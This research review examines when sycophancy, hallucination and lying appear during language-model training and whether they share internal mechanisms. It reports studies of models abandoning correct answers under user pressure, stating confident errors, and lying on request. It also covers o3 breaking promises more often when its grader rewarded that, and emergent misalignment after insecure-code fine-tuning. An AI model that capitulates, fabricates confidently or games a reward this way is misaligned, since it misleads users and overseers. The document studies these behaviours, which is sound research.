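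If the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to the wrong option in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up firm answers almost as often as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence should give up shaky answers more readily. Qwen2.5 Instruct behaved more like a model weighing evidence, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

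On this measure, capitulation arises during post-training, but not necessarily from rewarding preferred answers. Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base, capitulated most after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference optimization then lowered the rate. At least in that lineage, the behaviour appeared before the stage that rewards preferred answers, though the examples may have indirectly introduced the effects of such rewards. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased at every stage.

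Preference optimization can also teach a model to give in to users when the preference data contain very few examples of it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned right answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference optimization and 32% afterwards. The rate changed little during the reinforcement learning that followed. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training comparisons had a user correcting a fact. In those, the user was usually asking for something the model had missed, and both competing replies complied.

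The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. For about half of the comparisons, OLMo's developers had taken the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model, a simple way to make sure the preferred answer is better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to capitulate. Training on those comparisons alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the tiny model's answers the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of source models, how sycophantic one model was relative to the other predicted about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

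OLMo's developers wanted their model to match a larger model's quality, but it also picked up the larger model's habit of backing down. This differs from the usual explanation, in which raters favour agreement and optimization amplifies it. So a rise in capitulation during preference training doesn't prove that anyone preferred capitulation.

### Yielding before post-training

Huang and Cai (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, which uses a much larger sample of 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 from pretraining. They gave each model a short moral story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, making it "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made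 a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

Models drop these planted verdicts even after a neutral remark. OLMo 3 7B did so 46% of the time at the end of its first pretraining stage. Huang and Cai therefore measure capitulation as how much more often a model drops the verdict when the user disagrees than after a neutral remark.

In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model dropped the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage. This rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining to which the developers had added examples of instructions and answers. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first published checkpoint. But Apertus 8B's score stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

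Post-training then increased capitulation in some models and reduced it in others. Of the two assistants trained from the OLMo 3 7B base, one capitulated less than the base and the other more. Across 29 lineages, the typical change was 0.11. If rewarding approval reliably increased capitulation, most of the changes should be increases.

Post-training does determine which questions a model yields on. Llama 3.1 8B is the base for both Meta's own assistant and Hermes 3, made by another developer. On the peanut story, the probability that Hermes 3 would drop its verdict was 0.12 without an opposing opinion and 0.94 with one. For Meta's assistant, the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.60. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make a released model yield, after allowing for the verdicts that models drop without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, its own checkpoint after preference optimization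 removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while the best alternative model from the same base removed 19%. Base models predicted very little about their released versions, except for five OLMo models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without training on example answers in between. These kept much more of the base's pattern.

### Why the two studies disagree about capitulation

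Both studies find deference before post-training. On capitulation they seem to conflict, but they measured it in very different ways.

| | Yao and colleagues | Huang and Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Facts, mostly with four options | Mainly moral judgments with two verdicts |
| The answer under attack | The model's own, and correct | One the researchers wrote for it |
| The main test of pressure | An objection that names no alternative | An opinion that names the other verdict |
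| What counts as giving in | Every abandoned answer | Abandonment beyond that after a neutral remark |

Where the answer came from may matter most. Huang and Cai planted both verdicts on every story, so about half the time the model had to defend a view it wouldn't have chosen. The gap described by Yao and colleagues could then be small or even negative before the user spoke, and a slight push would be enough to change the verdict. Subtracting the effect of a neutral remark corrects for verdicts the model would drop anyway, but not for those it only just keeps.

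Naming an alternative answer also matters. When the user's second message named a wrong answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it in about half of cases, however firm it had been. The base models in the same study also gave in more often to a bare objection on the one dataset with two-option questions, where rejecting one answer suggests the other. So the results of Yao and colleagues get closer to those of Huang and Cai as the two studies' trials become more alike.

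Some of the disagreement is probably real. In OLMo 3 7B, challenges that name no alternative answer also began to change the model's answers during mid-training, about 2,000 steps after stated opinions did. Yao and colleagues didn't test that model. The best reading of the two studies is that base models can be talked out of a position they were given, but models become more likely to abandon their own correct answers mainly through training on how assistants reply. Some developers now start that training before pretraining ends.

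### Hallucination and the loss of doubt

False answers certainly appear before any training on human approval, since a base model that imitates its training text well must make errors. Post-training changes how confidently the model states its errors and how often it declines to answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how five base models and their post-trained versions answered 22,267 factual questions. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave it an average probability of at least 0.95 per token (a word or part of one). The base models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. The chat format explains only part of the increase. In a second comparison, post-trained models that received the questions without that format still made 4 to 14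 times as many confident errors as their base models.

The study's tables are inconsistent on some details, including whether post-training made the models more or less accurate overall, but they all show confident errors increasing. For Tülu 3, we can follow the increase stage by stage.

| Stage of Tülu 3 | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
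| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference optimization | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Most of the new confidence was justified, because confident right answers increased too. But at every stage, confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. The first increase came from imitating examples and the last from rewards for verifiably correct answers, so human approval can explain only part of the change.

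The same sharpening can make a model look less sycophantic while making its hallucinations harder to detect. As training leads the model to put more probability on one option, its answers become firmer in the sense that Yao and colleagues measure, and a suggestion placed before the question changes fewer of them. Anyone who looked only at the rates of the two behaviours might conclude that they have unrelated causes.

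Fine-tuning can also encourage hallucination through the content of the examples. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues studied fine-tuning models on facts they hadn't learned in pretraining. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, cite that study as evidence that such facts can increase hallucination. A plausible reason is that the model learns to give an answer of the expected form whether or not it has learned the relevant facts.

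Atmakuru and Goyal found that reinforcement learning can also teach false claims to models that reason before they answer. Suppose a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea, and then answers the question correctly. Standard reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so it reinforces everything the model wrote on the way, including the false claim. Across six open models, the ability to recall such false claims in a multiple-choice test rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false claims that the models made on questions outside the training set. The models learned claims they had retracted almost as well as the rest. They also became less likely to abstain from answering questions about the subjects of these claims.

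The increase is modest, and picking a false claim from a list isn't the same as stating it unprompted. Still, the result shows that training can add false information to a model even when the reward is entirely accurate about the final answer.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the same kind of training affects abstention. They trained four models on competition mathematics with rewards for correct answers, then gave them unanswerable questions. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model must work out which number it was. The original problem says the list starts at 1, but the altered version omits this, so many answers fit. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

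All four models abstained less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The training problems all had answers, so, as on most benchmarks, guessing was never penalised.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, which were unlike anything in this training, it reached 99%, compared with 9% after the standard training. Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by five percentage points or less. But the tests included no answerable factual questions, so the model may have begun declining factual questions whether or not they were answerable. A smaller Qwen model barely improved until unanswerable problems made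 up 30% of its training.

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model less willing to abstain depends on how the reward treats abstaining. *KARL* (2026) reviews research on reinforcement learning with automatic checks and concludes that the standard version tends to raise confidence and discourage abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

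### Lying

There is much less evidence on when lying appears. No published study seems to have tested one model for lies at every stage from base model to release, checking its statements against its own beliefs. Base models are awkward to test because they continue whatever text they receive. If that text opens a scene with a crooked car dealer, the model may write the dealer's lies as part of the fiction, without deceiving anyone.

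The nearest evidence concerns the ability to play such characters. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for directions, or patterns of internal activity, that go with a type of character. One type was sycophantic, and another, which they call "evil", harms and manipulates people and uses deception to do it. They could extract both directions after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant still made its replies more sycophantic or more malicious.

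Pretraining therefore gives a model what it needs to play a deceptive character, long before any training with rewards. But the researchers had to prompt or steer the model to bring the character out, and malice is broader than lying. Their example of an evil reply is advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, which is not a false statement.

Preference optimization weakened the effect of both directions. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation more than doubled at the same stage of OLMo 3 7B's training. A model can apparently become harder to push into a sycophantic character but more likely to back down when a user objects, so results for one measure of sycophancy may not hold for another.

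Other studies examine the stages after pretraining. Ren and colleagues infer from a comparison of 27 models that honesty scores probably reflect design decisions and fine-tuning as well as the capabilities that pretraining provides. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) tests fine-tuning by mixing harmful or faulty examples into ordinary training data. In one experiment, an honesty score fell by more than 20% when such examples made up 1% of the data. On a separate test of deception, Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change until they made up 30% of the data, and then its rate of deception rose only from 25.7% to 30.6%. Bad examples can therefore make a model less honest before preference optimization begins, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

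There is little evidence so far that preference optimization does the same. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a small model's lying rate rose from 21% to 25% after preference optimization that favoured the company, but the uncertainty range for the change ran from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 23.

Højmark and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's o3 show the clearest growth during training. When the model believed its grader rewarded breaking a promise, its rate of promise-breaking more than doubled during reinforcement learning. This shows that a reward can strengthen behaviour that looks like lying, but not where the behaviour came from, since the early version already broke its promise fairly often.

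| Behaviour | Base model | Fine-tuning on example answers | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Present, rarely with high confidence | More confident errors | More confident errors | More confident errors; less abstention unless the reward favours it |
| Deference | Present, though partly an echo of the prompt | Rises or falls, depending on the model | Rises or falls, depending on the model | Little separate evidence |
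| Capitulation | Rare for a model's own right answers; often present for planted verdicts | Present in every model tested | Rises or falls, depending on the data | Little change in OLMo 3 7B; a rise in OLMo 2 |
| Lying | No direct measurement; deceptive characters available on request | Bad examples can increase it | No clear effect in small tests | Promise-breaking rose in one run of o3 |

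## Whether the three use the same internal machinery

A model could learn sycophancy, hallucination and lying at different stages of training and still produce all three with the same internal parts. Researchers test this by reading and changing the activations of trained models. This requires open models, and most of those studied are small.

### Shared heads and shared directions

To compare two behaviours, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as false statements and true ones. They record the model's activations on both and take the difference:

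direction = average activation on false statements − average activation on true statements.

They also rank the attention heads by how much their output changes between the two sets. They then silence the top heads, replace those heads' output with output from another prompt, or delete the direction from the activations, and check which behaviours change.

Two behaviours can use the same heads but different directions. A head's output is a list of thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two. When a statement is false instead of true, the output changes by (3, 0). When the model agrees with an opinion instead of disagreeing, it changes by (0, 3). Both changes have length 3, so the head ranks equally high for both tasks. But their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, is 0. Silencing this head would affect both tasks, while deleting the first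 direction would affect only the judgment of false statements. Two behaviours can also use the same direction but different heads, because two heads can both write (3, 0).

### The case for a shared circuit

Manav Pandey makes the strongest claim for common machinery in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, Pandey used prompts in which a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", and compared those with wrong answers to those with right ones. For lying, Pandey asked the models whether statements were true or false, and compared the false statements with the true ones. The two tasks used different trivia questions, so shared names and topics can't explain any overlap in machinery.

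Pandey listed the top √*N* heads for each task in a model with *N* heads. Two random lists of that length would share (√*N*)²/*N* = 1 head on average. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the lists shared 13 of 15 heads. They shared 57 of 72 in Llama 3.1 70B and 16 of 40 in Phi-4, which had the smallest overlap. The median overlap across the twelve models was 67%.

Some heads are active in almost any task, so a fair comparison needs a higher baseline than chance. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, gave four to seven times the overlap expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. When Pandey removed the question of correctness from the second task, Gemma-2-2B's overlap fell to 5 of 15 heads.

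The connections between heads also matched in Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of 275 connections on the two tasks correlated at 0.993. But a head can have a large output with little effect on the result. When Pandey ranked heads by the effect of replacing each one's output, the top-15 lists for the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So in this model the heads were helping it disagree with wrong users. If they produced sycophancy, silencing them should have made it rarer. The two tasks appear to share a signal that a claim is wrong, and Gemma becomes more sycophantic without it.

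The effect varies a great deal between models and methods.

| Model | Intervention | Change in agreement with wrong users, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Silence the shared heads | +53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Silence the shared heads | −61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Replace the shared heads' output with its average | +3.5, no clear difference from random heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Delete the sycophancy direction | +10.5 |
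| Gemma-2-27B | Delete the sycophancy direction | +89.5 |

Pandey attributes the weak result for heads in the largest models to redundancy, since other parts can take over when 57 of 5,120 heads stop working. That is plausible, but it means the shared heads aren't necessary for the behaviour in those models. Redundancy can't explain the opposite result in Qwen3-8B, where the same kind of heads seem to support agreement.

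### How much rests on the word "lying"

In the main comparison, the model judges whether a statement it reads is true, without telling any lies itself. The sycophancy comparison also depends on whether a claim in the prompt is right, regardless of the model's answer. Both tasks therefore require the model to notice an error, either in a user's claim or in a bare statement, so a large overlap between them is unsurprising.

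The result still bears on Pandey's title. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong claim in one test, yet a simple classifier, trained on its activations to recognise wrong user claims, could also tell false statements from true ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations evidently carried information about the error. When Pandey asked Qwen3-8B directly whether statements were true or false, however, it was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Because the information affected neither the model's agreement nor its direct answers, it is weak evidence of a belief, so the agreement doesn't clearly count as a lie. Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy was 69%, may have agreed with some wrong claims simply because it didn't know they were wrong.

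Pandey also tested lying on request by telling the model it was a dishonest assistant and instructing it to assert a wrong answer. This is closer to lying, and it overlapped less with sycophancy in most of the seven models.

| Model | Top heads shared by sycophancy and false statements | Top heads shared by sycophancy and requested lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 27% |
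| Phi-4 | 40% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 36% |

For Gemma-2-2B, 40% is 5.5 times chance, which is within the range that Pandey found for unrelated tasks. The link is stronger in Qwen3-8B and Mixtral. Across all heads, not just the top ones, the rankings for the two behaviours correlated at 0.73 or more in every model. The two behaviours therefore probably share some machinery, but much less than the headline figure of 67% suggests. None of these experiments tests a model that lies to achieve a goal without being told to lie.

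The difference between heads and directions is clearest for agreement with opinions. Pandey used questions with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The top heads again overlapped far more than chance in all five models tested, but the direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors, with a cosine between −0.14 and 0.14. By comparison, the directions for sycophancy about facts and for detecting false statements had an average cosine between 0.43 and 0.81 at the top heads. Silencing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B slightly more likely to agree with opinions and Llama 3.3 70B slightly less likely.

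### What remains after training against sycophancy

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same base model but different post-training. Llama 3.3 agreed with wrong users 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1, but the number of shared top heads fell only from 57 to 51. Deleting the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 and by 10.5 in Llama 3.1.

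Pandey then ran a controlled version with preference optimization. The user was wrong in half of the 1,000 training comparisons and right in the other half, so a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A classifier trained on wrong user claims recognised false statements almost as well after this training, with its score falling from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed the classifier's scores even less.

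Pandey concludes that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit. What remains is a model's ability to recognise a false claim, which good training should leave alone, rather than the hidden fault that "masks" suggests. Deleting the direction had a larger effect in Llama 3.3, which could even mean that the newer model uses the signal more. Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B after preference optimization, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but its shared structure was also nearly unchanged. Since the structure stayed nearly the same both when sycophancy fell tenfold and when it rose, something else must determine how often a model gives in.

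### The heads that carry a user's opinion

A likely candidate is the part of the model that takes in what the user thinks. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, argue that Pandey's comparison of right and wrong claims probably found attention heads that reflect whether a claim is true rather than what the user thinks. They looked for the model's representation of the user's opinion, using science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until a user named a wrong option.

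They copied activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it. Let Δ be the lead of the right answer over the user's answer. The share of the opinion's effect that copying undoes is

(Δ<sub>copied</sub> − Δ<sub>opinion</sub>) / (Δ<sub>plain</sub> − Δ<sub>opinion</sub>).

Suppose the right answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it. If copying brings the two answers level, the share is (0 + 2)/(4 + 2), or a third. As a control, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two options, which changes the model's answer without stating an opinion. With the swapped letters, copying made almost no difference before layer 17, where the model starts to settle on an answer. With the opinion, copying began to make a difference around layer 12. The user's opinion was therefore already affecting the model's computation before the model chose an answer,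 which helps explain why the late layers favour the user's option.

A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion and little information about the right answer. Silencing them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy, although the signal was spread over more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-9B. Pandey found the opposite in Gemma-2-2B, but silenced different heads, which help the model detect that the user's answer is wrong.

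The early heads also work across different forms of deference. Eight of the top ten were the same when the user named the wrong answer only after the model had given the right one, and when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. Several of the other heads carried the model's original right answer, apparently to suppress it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, likewise found that influential heads respond to a user's expressions of doubt and write a direction that overlaps little with known truth directions. Deference and capitulation therefore seem to have partly separate machinery, as their different patterns in behaviour suggest.

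### Different directions within sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement with a wrong claim ("18 − 12 = 5"), agreement with a right one, and praise for the user, on questions the models could answer. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and then partly recovered. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

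Steering could change one behaviour with little effect on the others. Averaged over layers, steering along the sycophantic direction changed agreement with wrong claims by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9. The pattern also appeared on harder questions and in longer conversations, with smaller effects.

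This is compatible with Pandey's results. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is right, so a model with a signal for wrong claims should represent them differently. It is also compatible with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that removing weights behind sycophancy also made models less likely to accept good corrections. When Vennemeyer and colleagues' models agreed with a right claim, they would have given the same answer anyway, so agreeing didn't require deference. The experiment therefore separates sycophancy from agreement the model would have reached on its own, but not from justified deference.

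*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, July 2026) compares giving in with holding firm, separately for facts and for opinions, to find an internal direction for each kind of sycophancy. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the opinion direction could change the rate of sycophancy about opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. With separate directions, the researchers could reduce that rate to 7% without spoiling too many answers, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

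Gemma's close alignment seems to contradict Pandey, who found nearly unrelated directions for facts and opinions in every model tested. But Pandey's factual direction tracks whether the user is wrong, which doesn't apply to opinions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. A direction for giving in to the user can apply to both facts and opinions. The two studies also tested different generations of Gemma, which may explain some of the disagreement.

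Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three motives written into prompts for Gemma-2-9B: warmth, a wish for approval and avoidance of conflict. A classifier given only the text identified the condition with 57.8% accuracy, but the activations separated perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The prompts described different characters, which makes the perfect separation less impressive. Without those descriptions, classifiers still identified the motive from the situation 96.7% of the time, though Jain and colleagues accept that the classifiers may be picking up patterns in the wording.

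Approval-seeking, conflict avoidance and warmth used largely the same heads. Of 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two modes, and none was specific to either of those. The three modes also shared a strong direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift in behaviour, but deleting them from a sycophantic run changed little, so the directions can be enough to produce the behaviour without being necessary for it.

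### Whether there is one direction for falsehood

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues examine the link between sycophancy and other falsehoods more directly in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained classifiers on one kind of truth and tested them on others, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well across those five kinds, but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on sycophantic answers. But a classifier trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, including sycophantic answers and earlier tests of goal-directed deception such as concealed insider trading.

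So a common direction existed, but training on facts alone didn't find it. Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, with some applying almost everywhere, some to a few kinds of truth, and some to just one.

Whether two directions count as similar also depends on how one measures them. An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by their variance:

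similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b* / √(*a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*a* · *b*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b*),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Take *a* = (1, 3) and *b* = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted similarity is 91/109, or 0.83, and the two directions would sort most real activations alike. The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Low cosines in other studies may therefore exaggerate how separate two behaviours are.

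A direction that detects every kind of falsehood needn't be one the model uses to produce its answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the narrower directions slightly strengthened it. The general direction may be a blend of several narrower ones that is useful for monitoring the model but doesn't control its answers.

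Post-training also makes models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. Classifiers trained on facts scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic. Another possibility is that users persuade assistants more easily, so the classifiers find less sign that an assistant's wrong answer is false.

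### Why the results can all be right

Pandey's classifiers, trained on sycophancy and tested on false statements, scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey explains the gap from Ying and colleagues' result by arguing that ordinary classifiers also learn features specific to one task, which an average difference leaves out. But Pandey's own scores came from ordinary classifiers trained on full activations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

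A better one is that the studies measured different things. Suppose a user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney and the model agrees.

| What researchers tried to detect | Study |
|---|---|
| Which city the user favours | Chen and colleagues |
| Whether the user's claim is wrong | Pandey |
| Whether the model gives in or holds firm | *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* |
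| Whether the reply endorses a wrong claim, endorses a right one or praises the user | Vennemeyer and colleagues |
| Whether the model's answer departs from the one it gave without the user | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* |

A model can represent all of these at once, and the same heads can help write several of them in different directions. Timing also matters, because Pandey read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, while Ying and colleagues read them during the answer. A model might register that "Sydney" conflicts with what it has learned, then accept the user's claim and answer "Sydney" with no sign of a falsehood in its activations. Pandey's method would detect the conflict, but a classifier trained on factual statements would miss the sycophantic answer.

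### Where hallucination fits

Pandey's signal for wrong claims can't explain ordinary hallucination, because a model that never learned a fact has nothing to compare its answer with. The features that respond to known names and stop a model from declining to answer are a better candidate for a shared mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that they also affect lying.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest link between hallucination and sycophancy. The researchers searched for neurons, the single units in the layers between attention steps, whose activity best separated wrong answers from right ones. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to identify hallucinations on trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy across six models, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

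Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon right answers when users objected and comply with harmful requests. The researchers propose that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give people what they ask for even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. On this account, inventing an answer and yielding to an objection are both ways of complying. The neurons also predicted hallucination in the base models, so they probably formed before the models were trained for approval.

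If this held up, it would be good evidence that hallucination and sycophancy share a mechanism. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked part of it on two small Gemma models in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They could again predict hallucination from a few neurons, but silencing nine of them in Gemma 3 4B lowered the share of right answers slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. One would expect removing a cause of hallucination to raise that share, although their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may just have declined to answer more often.

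The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 closely matched the activity of neurons the method had left out, and a different way of fitting the classifier kept at most a quarter of them. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The neurons that Gao and colleagues amplified may therefore be samples from a much wider pattern. Similarly, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) finds that the useful signal in attention is spread over many heads, none of which its classifier selected on all four datasets.

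Huan and colleagues still provide the main comparison of hallucination and lying. When they switched off 12 attention heads in a model told to lie, its rate of wrong answers fell to its ordinary hallucination rate. Those heads matter for requested lies, but the remaining errors don't seem to depend on them. Together, these interventions cover only a few of the possible combinations.

| Components selected for | Effect on hallucination | Effect on sycophancy | Effect on lying |
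|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Small and hard to interpret | Amplifying them increases it | Not tested |
| Deference to a stated opinion | Not tested | Silencing them reduces it | Not tested |
| Lying on request | No clear reduction | Not tested | Silencing them reduces it |

A proper test would fill in the whole table for a single model, and it would need better comparisons than most studies have used. Comparing wrong answers with right ones mixes up what a model has learned with how it uses it. For hallucination, researchers should use facts the model hasn't learned and compare guessing with abstaining. For sycophancy, they should use facts it has learned and compare answers that give in to the user with answers that stay correct. For lying, they should give the model a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so, and compare its lies with its honest answers. They could then disable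 the components behind each behaviour and measure all three behaviours, along with how often the model accepts good corrections and answers questions it can answer correctly. Without those last two checks, a model that had only started rejecting corrections or declining to answer would seem to have lost all three behaviours.

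## Whether training one behaviour changes the others

Sycophancy, hallucination and lying could rise and fall together across models only because the models differ in many ways. A stronger test is to train a single model to show more or less of one behaviour and measure all three before and after. The two versions differ only in the added training. If the same mechanism produces all three behaviours, weakening it to reduce one should also reduce the others.

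Training one behaviour and checking whether the others change is a better test for a shared mechanism than for a shared pressure. If the shop assistant's manager forbids flattery but keeps the bonus for high ratings, the guessing and concealing may continue. To test for a shared pressure, researchers have to change the reward itself, as Liang and colleagues did in their simulated shop.

The table sets out what such experiments have found.

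| What researchers trained | Effect on hallucination | Effect on sycophancy | Effect on lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false answers, or abstention) | Rewarding abstention cuts it sharply | False answers seem to raise it, but harmless data can too; abstention not tested | False answers usually raise it; abstention not tested |
| Sycophancy (agreement, or a warm tone) | Warmth raises factual errors; rewarding agreement has no clear effect on calibration | Warmth raises it | A small rise |
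| Lying (honest admissions) | Not tested in the answers themselves | Not tested | Models admit more but otherwise behave the same |

The bottom row has two empty cells, and the top row has gaps for abstention training. Several of the other entries are weaker evidence than they look.

### The idea of a general character

The main reason to expect transfer comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or unethical answers to questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that the model learns to act like a character who would write such code. If that character also flatters, makes things up and lies, training any one of these behaviours should make the others more likely.

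Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside models in *Persona Vectors*. They studied malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination. The method needs only a description of the trait, which researchers turn into pairs of opposing instructions. For example, one pair in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model either to manipulate people and cause suffering or to promote their wellbeing. Researchers put the same questions to the model under both instructions, and a second model scores how strongly each reply shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference in average activations between the two sets of replies, and researchers can also use it to steer the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who adapted the method to base models, used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions for each trait, and kept another 20 questions for testing.

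*Persona Vectors* reports that fine-tuning on data written to bring out one trait could also raise the others. A general character would produce this pattern, but whether the result is evidence for one depends on what the vectors capture. The hallucination vector comes from a model told to make things up. Such a model may know the right answer, so its inventions are closer to lying on request, or to acting, than to guessing an answer it doesn't know. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives some support to the acting interpretation, finding that the malice and hallucination vectors both partly match a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose. Two traits could therefore rise together because both involve performing.

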